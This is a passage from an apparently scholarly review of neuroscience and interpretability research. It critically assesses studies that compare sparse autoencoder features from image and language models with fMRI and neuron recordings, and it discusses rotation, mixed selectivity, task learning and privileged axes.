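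Four studies have compared such features with fMRI responses directly. Longon and colleagues used photographs, as did *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025). *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) and *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used spoken language. In all four, the SAEs had learned only from a model's activations, not from brain data.

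| Study | People and stimuli | Left out of fitting | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longon and colleagues | 4 people, 10,000 photographs each | A fifth of the photographs at a time | Raw activations | 13.9% better for ResNet50, 3.5% better for a vision transformer |
| Mao and colleagues | 8 people, up to 10,000 photographs each | Nothing reported for the matching | A trained encoding model | Best single feature per voxel correlates at 0.24 on average |
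| Lepori and colleagues | 8 people, 200 sentences | A fifth of the sentences at a time | Raw activations and mismatched features | About equal to raw activations |
| Guo and colleagues | 8 people, 27 stories | Six or seven whole stories at a time | Random sets of features | Correlation of 0.285 for features that code meaning |

### A gain of 13.9%

The two photograph studies aren't independent, because both used recordings from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each saw 9,000 to 10,000 colour photographs up to three times. Longon and colleagues used data from the four people who completed all three showings, and averaged the responses to each photograph. They took activations from a late layer of ResNet50 and of a vision transformer, then used ridge regression to predict the responses of 7,000 to 9,000 voxels per person in the higher ventral stream, a part of visual cortex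 involved in recognising objects. When they replaced the activations with SAE codes, the predictions improved. They had expected this because voxels and network units may mix the same features differently.

The two percentages are most likely relative gains. Longon and colleagues describe a 13.9% increase in predictivity without giving the scores behind it. If the raw activations had scored 0.40, the SAE codes would score about 0.46 with a relative gain and 0.54 with an absolute one. They divided all scores by the same person's average noise ceiling, which leaves a relative gain unchanged. The percentages come from one person, and the other three showed very similar patterns.

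The split is sound because the regression was fitted without the test photographs and the SAEs were trained on ImageNet, a different image collection. Longon and colleagues describe a random SAE control for their regressions in general, but they give no score for it on the brain data in the text. If a random SAE improved the predictions by 10%, most of the ResNet50 gain would not come from learned features.

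The raw baseline also could have been stronger. ResNet50's late layers produce a set of activations for each position in the image, and the researchers used only the central position. The comparison is fair because the SAE started from the same activations, but it doesn't show whether an SAE would still help a regression that used every position.

### One feature for each voxel

Mao and colleagues matched each voxel to a single feature instead of letting the regression combine features. They searched the SAEs of six image models, with one SAE per layer, for the feature whose responses to the photographs were most similar to the voxel's. They standardized both sets of responses, so their similarity measure is the ordinary correlation.

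The average correlation was 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of a voxel's variance, with no correction for noise. The highest for any voxel was 0.76, but the average is a better summary because the maximum was selected from many thousands of voxels, each matched to the best of a very large number of features.

The researchers report no separate images for testing the matches, so searching for the best-matching features could have inflated the scores. A vision transformer with 12 layers and 12,288 features per layer has about 147,000 candidates. Across 9,000 photographs, the best of that many unrelated features would typically correlate with a voxel at only about 0.05. The search therefore can't explain most of the similarity, although the scores should be slightly lower on new photographs.

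A bigger problem is that they measured each feature before the rectifier, where it is just a weighted sum of the model's activations and the sparsity of the code plays no part. The natural baselines are the model's own units and an equal number of random directions. If a layer's activity varies mainly along a few dozen axes, the best of 12,288 random directions may come fairly close to the one that best predicts a voxel's response. But the main comparison was with a trained encoding model, which averaged 0.34.

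Even that comparison is hard to interpret. For one of the six models, a ResNet50 trained on pairs of images and captions, the encoding model averaged 0.19 while the best single features averaged 0.23. The encoding model can combine all the activations, so it shouldn't do worse than a single feature, which is one weighted sum of them, unless the two scores come from different images or the fitting went badly.

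Mao and colleagues also used other image collections to test what the matched features respond to. Features matched to voxels in a face-selective area responded most to faces, and results were similar for areas selective for bodies, scenes, words and food. The matches therefore carry over to new images in a broad sense. However, a direction only roughly related to faces would also pass this test, so it provides little evidence about whether the SAE found the right one.

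### Sentences and stories

In Lepori and colleagues' data, eight people each heard 200 sentences three times. The researchers ran the same sentences through Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and averaged each SAE feature over the words of a sentence. Their main dictionary had about 32,000 features in five nested sets. The first set has to give a rough reconstruction on its own, and each later set adds finer detail. The regression also included each sentence's surprisal, a measure of how improbable its words are under a language model.

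For each voxel, the lasso selected features using the training sentences and ridge regression refitted their weights, much as Yerxa and colleagues did with raw units. An average of 18 features per voxel predicted responses to left-out sentences about as well as the model's 2,304-dimensional activations. Features from a second, more standard sparse autoencoder predicted them somewhat less well. Both sets of features predicted responses better than a control that used features from the wrong sentences.

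That control shows that the features carry information about the sentences, which was not in doubt, but it doesn't test the directions. Testing them would require rotating the code and checking whether 18 blended features do as well as 18 original ones.

Earlier work on the same recordings also gave a reason to expect that few features would be enough. It found that two principal components capture most of the variance that generalizes. One reflects how hard a sentence is to process, and the other whether its meaning is concrete or abstract. Adding the model's features to surprisal improved predictions only in voxels that follow the concrete–abstract component, and not in those that respond to difficult sentences.

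Some of the selected features look meaningful. The lasso chose a feature for descriptions of places and scenes in 156 of the 160 "abstract" voxels, across all eight people. The feature's weight can be negative, so it can mark sentences to which these voxels respond weakly. Lepori and colleagues take such consistency across people as evidence that the features generalize across brains.

But the 160 voxels amount to far fewer than 160 independent tests, because the researchers picked them for following the same component and everyone heard the same sentences. For this analysis, the researchers also refitted the models on all 200 sentences, holding none out for testing. With 200 sentences and 32,000 unrelated candidates, the best candidate would typically correlate with a voxel at about 0.30 by chance. A feature that happened to fit the shared component would turn up in nearly all of these voxels.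 To find out whether the scenery feature is more than a chance match, the researchers would need to keep the selection fixed and test it on new sentences.

Two other frequently selected features have labels that could easily mislead. They are active only on the first word of a text, so averaging over a sentence turns them into a measure of its length. A voxel they predict may be sensitive to length, or to something that varies with it, so the prediction doesn't show that the cortex has a "first word" feature.

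Lepori and colleagues also found that the most general of the five nested sets predicted the brain best. They see this as a deeper correspondence between models and brains than a prediction score alone can show. But averaging over whole sentences and over all the neurons in a voxel removes fine distinctions, so general features would have an advantage even if the cortex also coded finer ones.

Guo and colleagues used a stricter split, leaving out six or seven whole stories at a time. This matters because neighbouring moments of a story are similar in both the text and the slow fMRI signal. Eight people each listened to 27 stories, which took about six hours. The researchers trained SAEs on every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4 then sorted the features into categories such as semantic and syntactic, and two annotators checked a sample. About 6,700 semantic features from GPT-2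 XL predicted the responses with a correlation of 0.285, compared with 0.310 for the model's best layers.

Random sets with the same number of features, or the same total variance, did significantly worse. The comparison shows which of the dictionary's features matter for prediction, but it can't show that the dictionary's directions are better than other directions, because the random sets were also drawn from the dictionary.

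Another of their tests comes closer. Before examining the SAE results, Guo and colleagues used three earlier lines of neuroscience research to predict which brain regions should respond to which kinds of meaning, such as emotion or places. The predicted and observed patterns had a rank correlation of 0.72. In a rotated code, each feature would mix emotion with places and everything else, so nobody could sort the features by meaning. SAE features also mapped the regions better than standard ratings of individual words did. But the test covers only 25 combinations of meaning and region, and each kind of meaning pools many features. A dictionary could therefore do well if each group of features spanned roughly the right space, even if the individual directions were wrong.

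In *Disentangling Superpositions*, Zeng and Gallant (2025) explain why researchers want sparse features even when they don't improve prediction. When several meanings overlap in a model's activations, different sets of regression weights can give identical predictions, so researchers can't tell from the weights what a voxel responds to most strongly. Zeng and Gallant therefore converted word embeddings into sparse concepts before fitting the regression. Lepori and colleagues' features, which depend on each word's context, predicted brain responses better than this earlier method. Sparse features make the weights easier to interpret, but the accuracy of that interpretation depends on the quality of the dictionary.

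### What a voxel hides

The voxels in the photograph studies are 1.8 millimetres wide, and a cube of cortex that size holds about 100,000 neurons. Suppose a voxel contains just two neurons, one that responds only to faces and one that responds only to food. Its average response is 0.5 to a face and 0.5 to food. Two mixed neurons that each respond at 0.5 to both would produce the same average, so the voxel's response can't distinguish pure selectivity from mixed selectivity.

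The problem is more general. Let r be the responses of the N neurons in a voxel, and let the voxel's signal be their average, a · r, where every entry of a is 1/N. For any rotation Q that leaves a in place,

a · (Qr) = (Qᵀa) · r = a · r

Each such rotation changes the tuning of the individual neurons but not the voxel's signal. One voxel therefore constrains one direction in an N-dimensional space, leaving the other N − 1 free to rotate. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, also point out that a voxel is already a linear combination of neurons.

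Pooling also makes a low score hard to interpret. If a voxel averages neurons tuned to 50 unrelated features in equal measure, it correlates with each feature at only 0.14, even without noise. Mao and colleagues' average of 0.24 could therefore come from a correct dictionary or a poor one.

High scores on fMRI data are most likely where neighbouring neurons share a preference, as they do in face-selective areas. Averaging the neurons' responses preserves the shared preference but loses the differences between them. Researchers can therefore use fMRI to test whether a dictionary has a direction for faces, but it is of little use for testing whether the dictionary distinguishes between faces as the neurons do.

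### The nearest tests on single neurons

*Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* (2019) learned a sparse dictionary from natural scenes and used it as the first stage of models that predict the responses of single neurons in macaque primary visual cortex. This also let the researchers describe each neuron's receptive field as a combination of dictionary entries. The study comes close to answering the question, but its dictionary came from the images themselves, as in Olshausen and Field's original work, and not from a network's activations.

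Higgins and colleagues (2021) came close to this test, using directions learned by a network. According to Klindt and colleagues, Higgins's team trained 400 networks to compress face images into a small number of separate variables, then compared these variables with 159 neurons in a face-selective area of macaque cortex. In networks that separated the variables better, the variables also matched the neurons better one-to-one. This tests the axes, since rotating a network's variables would spoil a one-to-one match. However, the networks had few variables and no superposition to undo, and the images were all faces.

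In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Hebart (2026) decomposed the object similarities in 162 vision models into non-negative dimensions and counted how often each dimension reappeared. Models with more universal dimensions, meaning those that reappeared often, were better at predicting activity in macaque inferotemporal (IT) cortex. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions and also found some that recur across networks with very different designs and tasks.

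Hebart's result suggests that recurring dimensions matter for biological vision, but the correlation is across models, and a model with many such dimensions might predict neurons well for some other reason. To test the dimensions themselves, one could remove them from a model's activations and see whether prediction accuracy falls more than it does after removing other dimensions with the same variance.

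The missing experiment seems feasible, since recordings of macaque neurons responding to hundreds of images already exist, as do SAEs for many image models. A researcher could replace the raw units in Yerxa and colleagues' lasso analysis with dictionary features and add a rotated dictionary for comparison.

### Dictionaries learned from recordings

Researchers have also learned directions from brain activity itself. They have mostly checked whether these directions make sense or match known ones, and have rarely tested whether the directions predict neural responses that weren't used in fitting.

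Klindt and colleagues analyzed two sets of recordings from macaque IT cortex: 449 recording sites with 1,379 images of faces and objects, and the 159 face-area neurons with 2,100 face images. They used k-means clustering to group images that evoked similar population responses, and took the average response of each group as a direction. To score each direction automatically, they gave a program the images that activate the direction most. The program then used an image network's measure of visual similarity to pick which of two further images also activates the direction strongly. It did better with the cluster directions than with single neurons in both sets of recordings.

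The result doesn't establish that visual cortex uses superposition, though the researchers conclude that it may. A population could have one neuron that responds only to red and another that responds only to roundness. The images that most activate the first neuron would be red things of every shape. A cluster direction for round red things would pick out tomatoes and red balls, which look more alike than those images do. The direction would therefore score as more interpretable than the neuron, even though the population has no superposition and its single neurons are the correct units. Klindt and colleagues also found a gap between clusters and single units in untrained image networks, so the gap can arise without learned features.

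A test on the Natural Scenes Dataset checked whether the directions carry over to new data. Cluster directions matched better than single voxels did, both between people and between two scanning sessions. But a direction that combines many voxels also averages out their noise. If 20 voxels carry the same signal and each correlates at 0.2 between sessions, their average correlates at 0.83. Principal components are a better baseline than single voxels because they also combine many voxels.

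The comparison also risks being circular. The researchers transferred a direction to a second brain by averaging that brain's responses to the images in the original cluster. If they use the same images for the comparison, they are testing the direction on images that helped define it.

Sparse Component Analysis (SCA) addresses the rotation problem more directly. Zimnik, An and colleagues, in *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity*, wanted to find groups of signals, called factors, that do different jobs in the same population. Let X hold the firing rates, with one row per moment and one column per neuron. A matrix U turns rates into factors, and V turns factors back into rates. SCA chooses both to minimise

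‖W(X − XUV)‖² + λ₁‖XU‖₁ + λ₂‖VVᵀ − I‖²

The first term is the reconstruction error, weighted by W so that moments of high activity don't dominate those of low activity. The second sums the absolute values of the factors, which favours factors that are inactive most of the time. The third pushes the factors' directions in activity space towards being perpendicular.

Rotating the factors leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the sparsity term determines which rotation is chosen. Suppose two factors are each active at strength 1 for one second and overlap for t seconds. Their absolute values add up to 2 over the whole period, and to √2 × (2 − t) after a 45° rotation. If the factors never overlap, the rotated total is 2.83, so the original factors are sparser. Once t exceeds 2 − √2, or about 0.59 seconds, the rotated factors are sparser and SCA returns the wrong answer. Zimnik and colleagues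 accept this limit, arguing that if two signals are nearly always active together, it's unclear whether they belong to separate processes.

In motor cortex recordings from monkeys reaching for targets, SCA separated factors for preparing the movement, carrying it out and holding the arm in place. When monkeys turned a pedal by hand, it found similar factors and another set for stopping, and the same sets reappeared in bouts of different lengths. Much of this agrees with the results of supervised methods, where researchers specified which moments to compare. This agreement is better evidence than a judgement of interpretability, because SCA could have failed to find the known factors. But it doesn't show that the factors predict held-out responses, which could be tested directly by fitting them on short bouts and measuring how well they reconstruct activity in long ones. SCA is also unsuitable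 for finding features in superposition, because its directions are nearly perpendicular.

*A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery* (2025) describes NLDisco, a software pipeline that applies sparse dictionary learning to many kinds of neural recordings. In validation on synthetic data, NLDisco recovers the true features. This shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but not whether its features predict the responses of recorded neurons.

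Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, trained an SAE on the internal activity of POYO+ rather than directly on neural recordings. POYO+ is a transformer that had learned to decode stimuli and behaviour from calcium imaging of 256 mice. Their stimuli were striped patterns drifting in one of eight directions at one of five speeds. When they inserted the SAE into the transformer, the transformer's accuracy fell from about 45% to just over 40% for both direction and speed. Guessing would give 12.5% for direction and 20% for speed. The typical SAE feature was active for 40% of the combinations of direction and speed, compared with 90% for the transformer's own units.

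This is evidence that the SAE makes the transformer easier to interpret, but it is weaker evidence about mouse cortex. The SAE sits just before the transformer's output, where training had already rewarded activity that separates directions and speeds. Freeman and colleagues also mapped each feature's preferences using the transformer's own output probabilities rather than the patterns the mice saw.

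The results on cell types are more informative, because the transformer wasn't trained to identify cell types. A separate decoder identified two types of inhibitory neuron from the SAE features, with whole recording sessions held out. When the researchers removed the features associated with one type, accuracy for that type fell from 0.73 to 0.56, while accuracy for the other didn't change significantly. The decoder still did fairly well without those features, partly because some features carried information about both types.

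An anonymous 2026 release, *BatchTopK sparse autoencoder over BrainLM token activations*, has the same limitation. On validation data, the SAE explains about 92% of the variance in the activations of BrainLM, a model trained on resting-state fMRI, but this doesn't measure how much of the variance in the fMRI signal it explains.

The most direct way to compare brain and model features may be to learn one dictionary for both. *Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features* (2026) decomposes fMRI responses and a language model's activations into one set of sparse features. It labels each feature as shared, brain-specific or model-specific, depending on which responses the feature helps to predict. Language about the body, family and action tended to be brain-specific, while colloquial expressions tended to be model-specific. The method can find features that the model lacks, which regression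 from a fixed dictionary can't do. But because the dictionary is learned partly from brain data, it has to be tested on brain responses that weren't used to learn it.

### What a better prediction means

Even a gain that remained after all these controls would not show what the model and the brain have in common. A dictionary feature labelled "dog" might respond to the texture of fur and still predict a voxel that responds to the shape of a dog, because the two nearly always occur together in photographs.

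*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (August 2026) supports this worry, concluding that networks align with human visual processing because the two represent similar texture-like features, not because they share a representation of overall shape. The paper starts from a puzzle about how well networks predict neural responses. Researchers often take this success as a sign that networks and brains recognise objects in the same way, yet making networks better at recognising objects doesn't reliably make them better at predicting the brain.

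An earlier experiment shows how to test the idea. Loke (2024), working with Groen and Scholte, used EEG to record electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people as they viewed natural images, versions that kept only the texture, and versions that kept only the object. They also ran the images through five networks. Features computed from the texture versions predicted people's responses to images just as well as features from the originals, so the networks' information about overall shape added little to the predictions.

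EEG may exaggerate the role of texture, because each electrode picks up activity from much more tissue than a voxel does. *Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment* (2025) attributes the networks' success in predicting EEG mainly to basic scene parsing about a tenth of a second after an image appears. In that study, early network layers predicted the signal better than the deeper layers specialized for naming objects.

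Results from single neurons are more varied. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) used neurons' responses to guide two image generators, one that tends to produce textures and another that tends to produce whole objects. The object generator performed better relative to the texture generator in later areas of the ventral stream than in earlier ones. Texture may therefore explain much of the match in early areas and less of it in later ones. The generators also differ in architecture and training, so the comparison isn't purely between textures and objects.

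A researcher can't tell from ordinary photographs, however many are held out, whether a dictionary's "dog" feature responds to fur or to shape. Testing the feature on texture-only and shape-only versions of the images would separate the two explanations, and these versions would serve as new conditions for cross-condition generalization.

Linear prediction scores can also hide other differences. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways and their alignment to neural networks* notes that networks trained to categorize objects predict responses in three visual pathways about equally well, although the pathways are thought to serve different functions (recognizing objects, guiding action, and perceiving motion and social information). The researchers therefore extracted sparse components from each pathway's responses to look for tuning differences that the linear models had missed.

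The clearest demonstration comes from experiments that use a model to control neurons. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* started with models that predicted the responses of a monkey's IT neurons to natural images about equally well. For each neuron, the fitted regression weights define a direction in the model's activity. The researchers altered images step by step to move the model's activity along that direction, then showed them to the same monkey the next day. Images from a network trained to resist small distortions raised and lowered the neurons' firing as predicted, but those from a standard ResNet had a much weaker effect. The ResNet had mostly changed textures, such as patches of fur, while the other network had strengthened outlines, such as face-like curves. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates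 Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports similar differences among leading models.

The same procedure would work with a dictionary. A researcher could choose the feature that best predicts a neuron's responses, synthesise images in which only that feature becomes stronger, and test whether the neuron's firing changes as predicted. The researcher could then repeat the test with images made from a rotated dictionary. If both sets of images controlled the neuron equally well, the result would give no reason to prefer the dictionary's own directions to the rotated ones, even if its features had predicted the neuron's response to every held-out photograph.

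## How does coding in cortex differ from coding in models?

A dictionary learned from a model can fail to predict a neuron's responses because the dictionary is wrong, because of trial noise or incomplete sampling, or because the neuron uses a code that the dictionary can't express. A dictionary describes activity as a sum of features, while neurons in prefrontal cortex can combine variables non-additively. Cortical responses also depend on what the animal is doing, how long it has trained and how much time has passed since the stimulus appeared, and most models have no close counterpart to these influences.

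### Is mixed selectivity superposition?

Neurons with mixed selectivity and model units in superposition both respond to several different things. In superposition, however, the feature vectors add up, and the population codes more features than it has units. Rigotti and colleagues' prefrontal recordings don't fit a sum of task and object features, because the effect of an object depended on the task and on the other object. The recordings also can't show whether there were more features than neurons, because they covered 237 neurons but only 24 conditions, and the responses to 24 conditions can be described with 24 features or fewer.

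Linear mixed selectivity is closer to superposition because each neuron's firing rate is a weighted sum. It is unclear how common each kind of mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* (2022) found only limited nonlinear mixing in prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex, though more in prefrontal. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022), a review, describes mixing as nonlinear and reports that purely linear mixing has appeared only marginally in recordings. Both findings can be true if most neurons responded to only one of the variables tested.

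A neuron in visual cortex can look like a polysemantic unit in a network. For example, it might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce considered two explanations. The neuron may code unrelated things in superposition, or it may respond to a small local feature that all three pictures share. In the experiment described earlier, responses from one recording site guided the texture and object generators to very different pictures, but both had a similar orange-red patch in the same place.

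To test this across sites, the researchers mapped which parts of the images best predicted firing. The maps from the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 when they came from the same site and 0.004 when they came from different sites. Wang and Ponce therefore favour shared local features, though they allow that superposition may occur at some moments in the response. The evidence is fairly weak because a correlation of 0.13 is small. Most of the recordings also pooled several neurons, so even clearly unrelated preferences at a site would not have shown that a single neuron had both.

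### Predicting the fourth condition

Four conditions are enough to test whether effects add. Suppose a neuron has these average rates, in spikes per second:

| | Object A | Object B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition task | 5 | 9 |
| Recall task | 7 | 4 |

In the recognition task, switching from object A to object B raises the rate by 4. If the effects of task and object add, the same switch should raise the rate from 7 to 11 in the recall task. The recorded rate for object B in the recall task is 4, so the interaction is 4 − 11 = −7.

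The interaction combines four averages, so its standard error is twice that of a single average. If the rate varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 6, ten trials per condition give a standard error of 3.8, and an interaction of −7 could easily be noise. With 40 trials per condition, the standard error is 1.9 and the result is convincing.

Some interactions depend only on the scale of measurement. If object B multiplied the rate by 1.8 in both tasks, the fourth rate would be 12.6, 1.6 more than the sum predicts, but the logarithms of the rates would add exactly. No change of scale can remove the interaction in the table, because object B raises the rate in one task and lowers it in the other.

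Klindt and colleagues, in *From superposition to sparse codes*, applied the same arithmetic to a vision transformer, with f standing for the network's response to a picture:

f(pink elephant) ≈ f(elephant) + f(pink ball) − f(ball)

In the example, "pink" shifted the activity in about the same direction for a ball as for an elephant. But effects that are only approximately additive leave room for small interactions, and in a model without noise, even a tiny interaction can make a new grouping of conditions separable, as slightly lifting one corner of the square does. A fair comparison would use the same conditions in the model and the animal, and report the share of the variance between condition averages that the additive effects explain. The researcher would have to correct the neural data for noise, which otherwise looks like interaction.

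### Two ways a dictionary can handle an interaction

Suppose a dictionary has one entry for "recall" and one for "object B", and each has the same strength whenever it is active. The dictionary then misses the interaction and predicts a rate of 11 for the fourth condition, however many trials the researcher uses for fitting.

The dictionary could instead have an entry for each combination, such as "object B in recall". It can then reproduce all four averages exactly and will do well on held-out trials. The sparsity penalty favours this solution, as in Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes. But if the researcher holds out every trial with object B in recall, the entry for that combination is never active during fitting, so ridge regression leaves its weight at zero and the dictionary provides no information about that combination. A good score on held-out trials therefore doesn't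 show whether a dictionary has found the parts of a code or only lists the conditions.

The dense responses in Rigotti and colleagues' recordings rule out a code with one neuron per condition, but they could still come from a sparse code, because one dictionary entry can add activity to many neurons. If each of the 24 conditions activated a single entry of its own, and each entry excited a random half of the neurons, a typical neuron would respond in about 12 conditions. The population would also be high-dimensional, as the recorded one was.

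This reply is correct, but it makes the dictionary hard to refute, because a list of 24 entries can reproduce any 24 average responses. Such a list also doesn't explain why, in Bernardi and colleagues' monkey recordings, decoders for some variables worked on conditions they weren't trained on. A good dictionary for those recordings would need entries that several conditions share as well as entries for combinations.

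A dictionary with entries for pairs of variables would be a testable compromise. In Rigotti and colleagues' task, these entries could include "C then A", "C first in recall" and "A second in recall". Each is also active in conditions other than "recall, C then A", so the researcher could hold out that condition and still predict it. Together, the single variables, the pairs and the common offset account for 19 of the 24 dimensions. The prediction fails only to the extent that the neurons use the other five, which describe interactions among all three variables.

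Holding out a condition this way requires a lot of data. If every condition has the same number of trials, the noise variance of the prediction is 3.8 times that of a measured average, compared with 0.5 times for a purely additive model. A poor score could therefore come from noise in the prediction or from three-way interactions.

### Movement and internal state

An animal's movements and alertness affect its cortical activity even when the stimulus stays the same. Manley and colleagues measured the size of these effects by imaging up to a million neurons almost simultaneously across the mouse cortex. According to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, the microscope can record 100 times as many neurons at once as before. Half of the variance lay in the 16 behaviour-related dimensions mentioned earlier, and the researchers attribute the many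 smaller ones to internal variables. These patterns were fine-grained and spread across the cortex, so a recording from one small area would capture them poorly.

A dictionary learned from an image model has no access to any of this. The effect on its score depends on how the researcher presents the images. Suppose the images contribute a variance of 1 to a neuron's responses, the animal's state contributes another 1, and private noise contributes 2. If the ten repeats of each image are spread over the session, the state averages out along with the noise, and a perfect image model has a correlation of 0.88 with the average responses. This is the noise ceiling, so the model gets the maximum score.

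If all ten repeats of an image come in quick succession, the animal may be in the same state for all of them, and that state then looks like part of the response to the image. The estimated ceiling rises to 0.95, but the perfect image model's correlation falls to 0.67, so the model appears to reach only 71% of what is possible. A similar problem arises if some images reliably make the animal move, and spreading out the repeats doesn't solve it. Researchers can add running, whisker movements and pupil size to the regression, but these won't account for internal variables that have no outward sign.

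An image network has no body and nothing that corresponds to these signals. The closest counterpart in a language model is the earlier text in the prompt, which changes the model's response to a given word. But the researcher knows that text exactly and can keep it the same.

### Learning and task engagement

Cortical codes also change as an animal learns. In *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) recorded from visual area V4 over weeks while two monkeys learned to distinguish orientations in noisy images. Each monkey learned two versions of the task, one with horizontal and vertical patterns and one with the two diagonals.

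The researchers measured how much of the neurons' information about orientation was redundant:

I_redundancy = I_shuffle − I_real

I_real is the linear Fisher information in the recorded population, essentially the squared signal-to-noise ratio of the best linear decoder. I_shuffle is the same quantity after the trial shuffling described earlier, which removes noise correlations.

Redundancy was near zero at the start of training in all four cases. By the end, about half of the information in an average neuron was also present in the other recorded neurons. Redundancy was higher in sessions where the monkeys had learned the task better, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.74. A common view of learning predicts the opposite, that training makes a population more efficient by removing redundancy.

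The total information in the recorded neurons rose with learning in three of the four cases and didn't fall in the fourth, while the information in individual neurons rose in all four. Liu and colleagues explain this as feedback from areas involved in the decision. Once the monkey has learned the task, these areas send their current estimate of the orientation back to V4, so each neuron there also carries information from other neurons. The redundancy also grew within single trials, as this account predicts.

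At the end of each session, the monkeys viewed the stimuli passively, without performing the task. Late in training, redundancy in the same neurons on the same day was significantly lower during passive viewing than during the task in three of the four cases. This further supports the feedback explanation, because a permanent change in the connections from the eye to V4 can't easily explain the difference. However, the researchers didn't block the feedback, and connections within V4 might also spread the information.

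A pseudo-population has no noise correlations, so its information corresponds to I_shuffle. In these monkeys, that estimate would have been about right before training but roughly twice the true value afterwards. By the formula given earlier, an average noise correlation of only about 0.06 would halve the information in 17 equally tuned neurons, which is the size of one of the study's samples.

Redundancy has less effect on an encoding model that predicts average responses, because shuffling trials leaves the averages unchanged. But the rise in information per neuron means the task-relevant signal became stronger relative to the noise. The same dictionary, if it codes orientation, could therefore predict responses recorded late in training better than those recorded early. Researchers should compare dictionaries on recordings from the same stage of learning and the same task.

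Training also changes a model's code, and researchers can save copies of the model at any stage. Once training ends, an image network responds to an image in the same way whether or not a task requires it. In a language model, an instruction in the prompt can have an effect similar to task engagement, because it changes the activity for the words that follow. But a standard language model has no direct feedback from higher to lower layers, so the lower layers receive a conclusion reached in the higher layers only after the model has written it as text.

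### Tuning that shifts during a response

A neuron can also change its preferences within a fraction of a second. Wang and Ponce compared the time course of responses to the optimized textures and objects. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT), the textures evoked stronger responses from 50 to 90 milliseconds after the image appeared, and the objects evoked stronger responses from 110 milliseconds onwards. Averaged over the whole response, the two were about equal. In V4, the textures also evoked stronger responses early on, but the objects never evoked stronger responses than the textures.

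Wang and Ponce repeated the experiment with units in artificial networks. Every layer, even the final classification layer, responded more strongly to the optimized textures than to the optimized objects. They suggest that the networks differ from PIT because they lack these changes over time. That is plausible, but the networks also differ from the monkeys in training and architecture, and the experiment didn't test whether adding dynamics to a network would change its preferences.

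*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) studied the timing more closely by fitting each neuron's preferred directions for faces and for other objects in successive 20-millisecond windows. For comparison, it repeated the analysis on 126 face-selective AlexNet units, used as model neurons that each have one fixed direction for both faces and objects.

Averaging over time can make a correct feature look like a poor match. Suppose a neuron's early response follows one feature and its late response follows another, unrelated feature of equal variance. Even without noise, each feature correlates at only 0.71 with the time-averaged response, although it perfectly matches the response in its own time window. Researchers should therefore score features separately for early and late responses.

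Each unit in a feedforward network has one value per image, so it has no separate early and late responses. A researcher could compare early cortical responses with shallow layers and late ones with deep layers, using the training images to choose the layers. Recurrent networks match cortex more closely because their units' values change over several steps. Language models process text in sequence, but in the usual design later words can't change the activity already computed for earlier ones. A later position can carry a revised interpretation of an earlier word.

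### Do single neurons have a special status?

Matching dictionary features to individual neurons makes sense only if the neurons' own axes matter. If the cortex could just as well use any rotation of its activity, we would have no reason to expect a feature to resemble a single neuron. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, using several types of brain recordings and networks trained on natural images and sounds. They found that the axes were privileged, meaning that they were consistent between individuals, between networks with different designs, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input.

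Constraints on single units could explain why. A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, so many rotations of a population's activity are impossible. For example, if two neurons have the activity patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), a 45° rotation would make one of the rates negative. Rectifiers place a similar constraint on artificial units. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* trains networks to match or avoid the axes of a reference network, to test whether such constraints make certain axes useful for a task. Khosla and colleagues also report that the privileged axes require fewer active neurons and less wiring.

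The case for privileged axes is weaker in a language model's residual stream. No rectifier acts on its individual coordinates, and rotating the stream while adjusting the weights to match doesn't change the model's behaviour. But training may still favour some axes over others, for instance because the usual optimizer adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested how well individual coordinates in 12 language models match the units or voxels of a target system. For each unit or voxel, they used training sentences to find the model coordinate with the strongest correlation, then measured that correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated the test after randomly rotating the model's activity. The brain data were the language areas' fMRI responses to sentences, and the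 researchers held out whole passages.

| Target | Original axes | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| fMRI, first experiment | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| fMRI, second experiment | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The original axes did better on average in every model, but only slightly. Most of the match remains after a random rotation, and a correlation of 0.07 corresponds to only 0.5% of a voxel's variance. The advantage appears to come mostly from training. In a separate comparison of models that differed only in random seed and data order, the advantage was 0.003 before training, not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 at the end.

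De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that best matched each target on the training data. On held-out data, this rotation did better than the original axes for every model and target, usually by a wide margin. They therefore call the axes "partially canonical". They report that the original axes come much closer to the best rotation in sensory cortex and image networks. They suggest that language may require units to take part in more kinds of computation, but it is an open question whether the difference reflects language itself or current language models.

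The brain comparison rotated only the models' activity, not the voxels, so it provides evidence about the models' axes but not about the axes of single neurons, whose activity is averaged together in each voxel.

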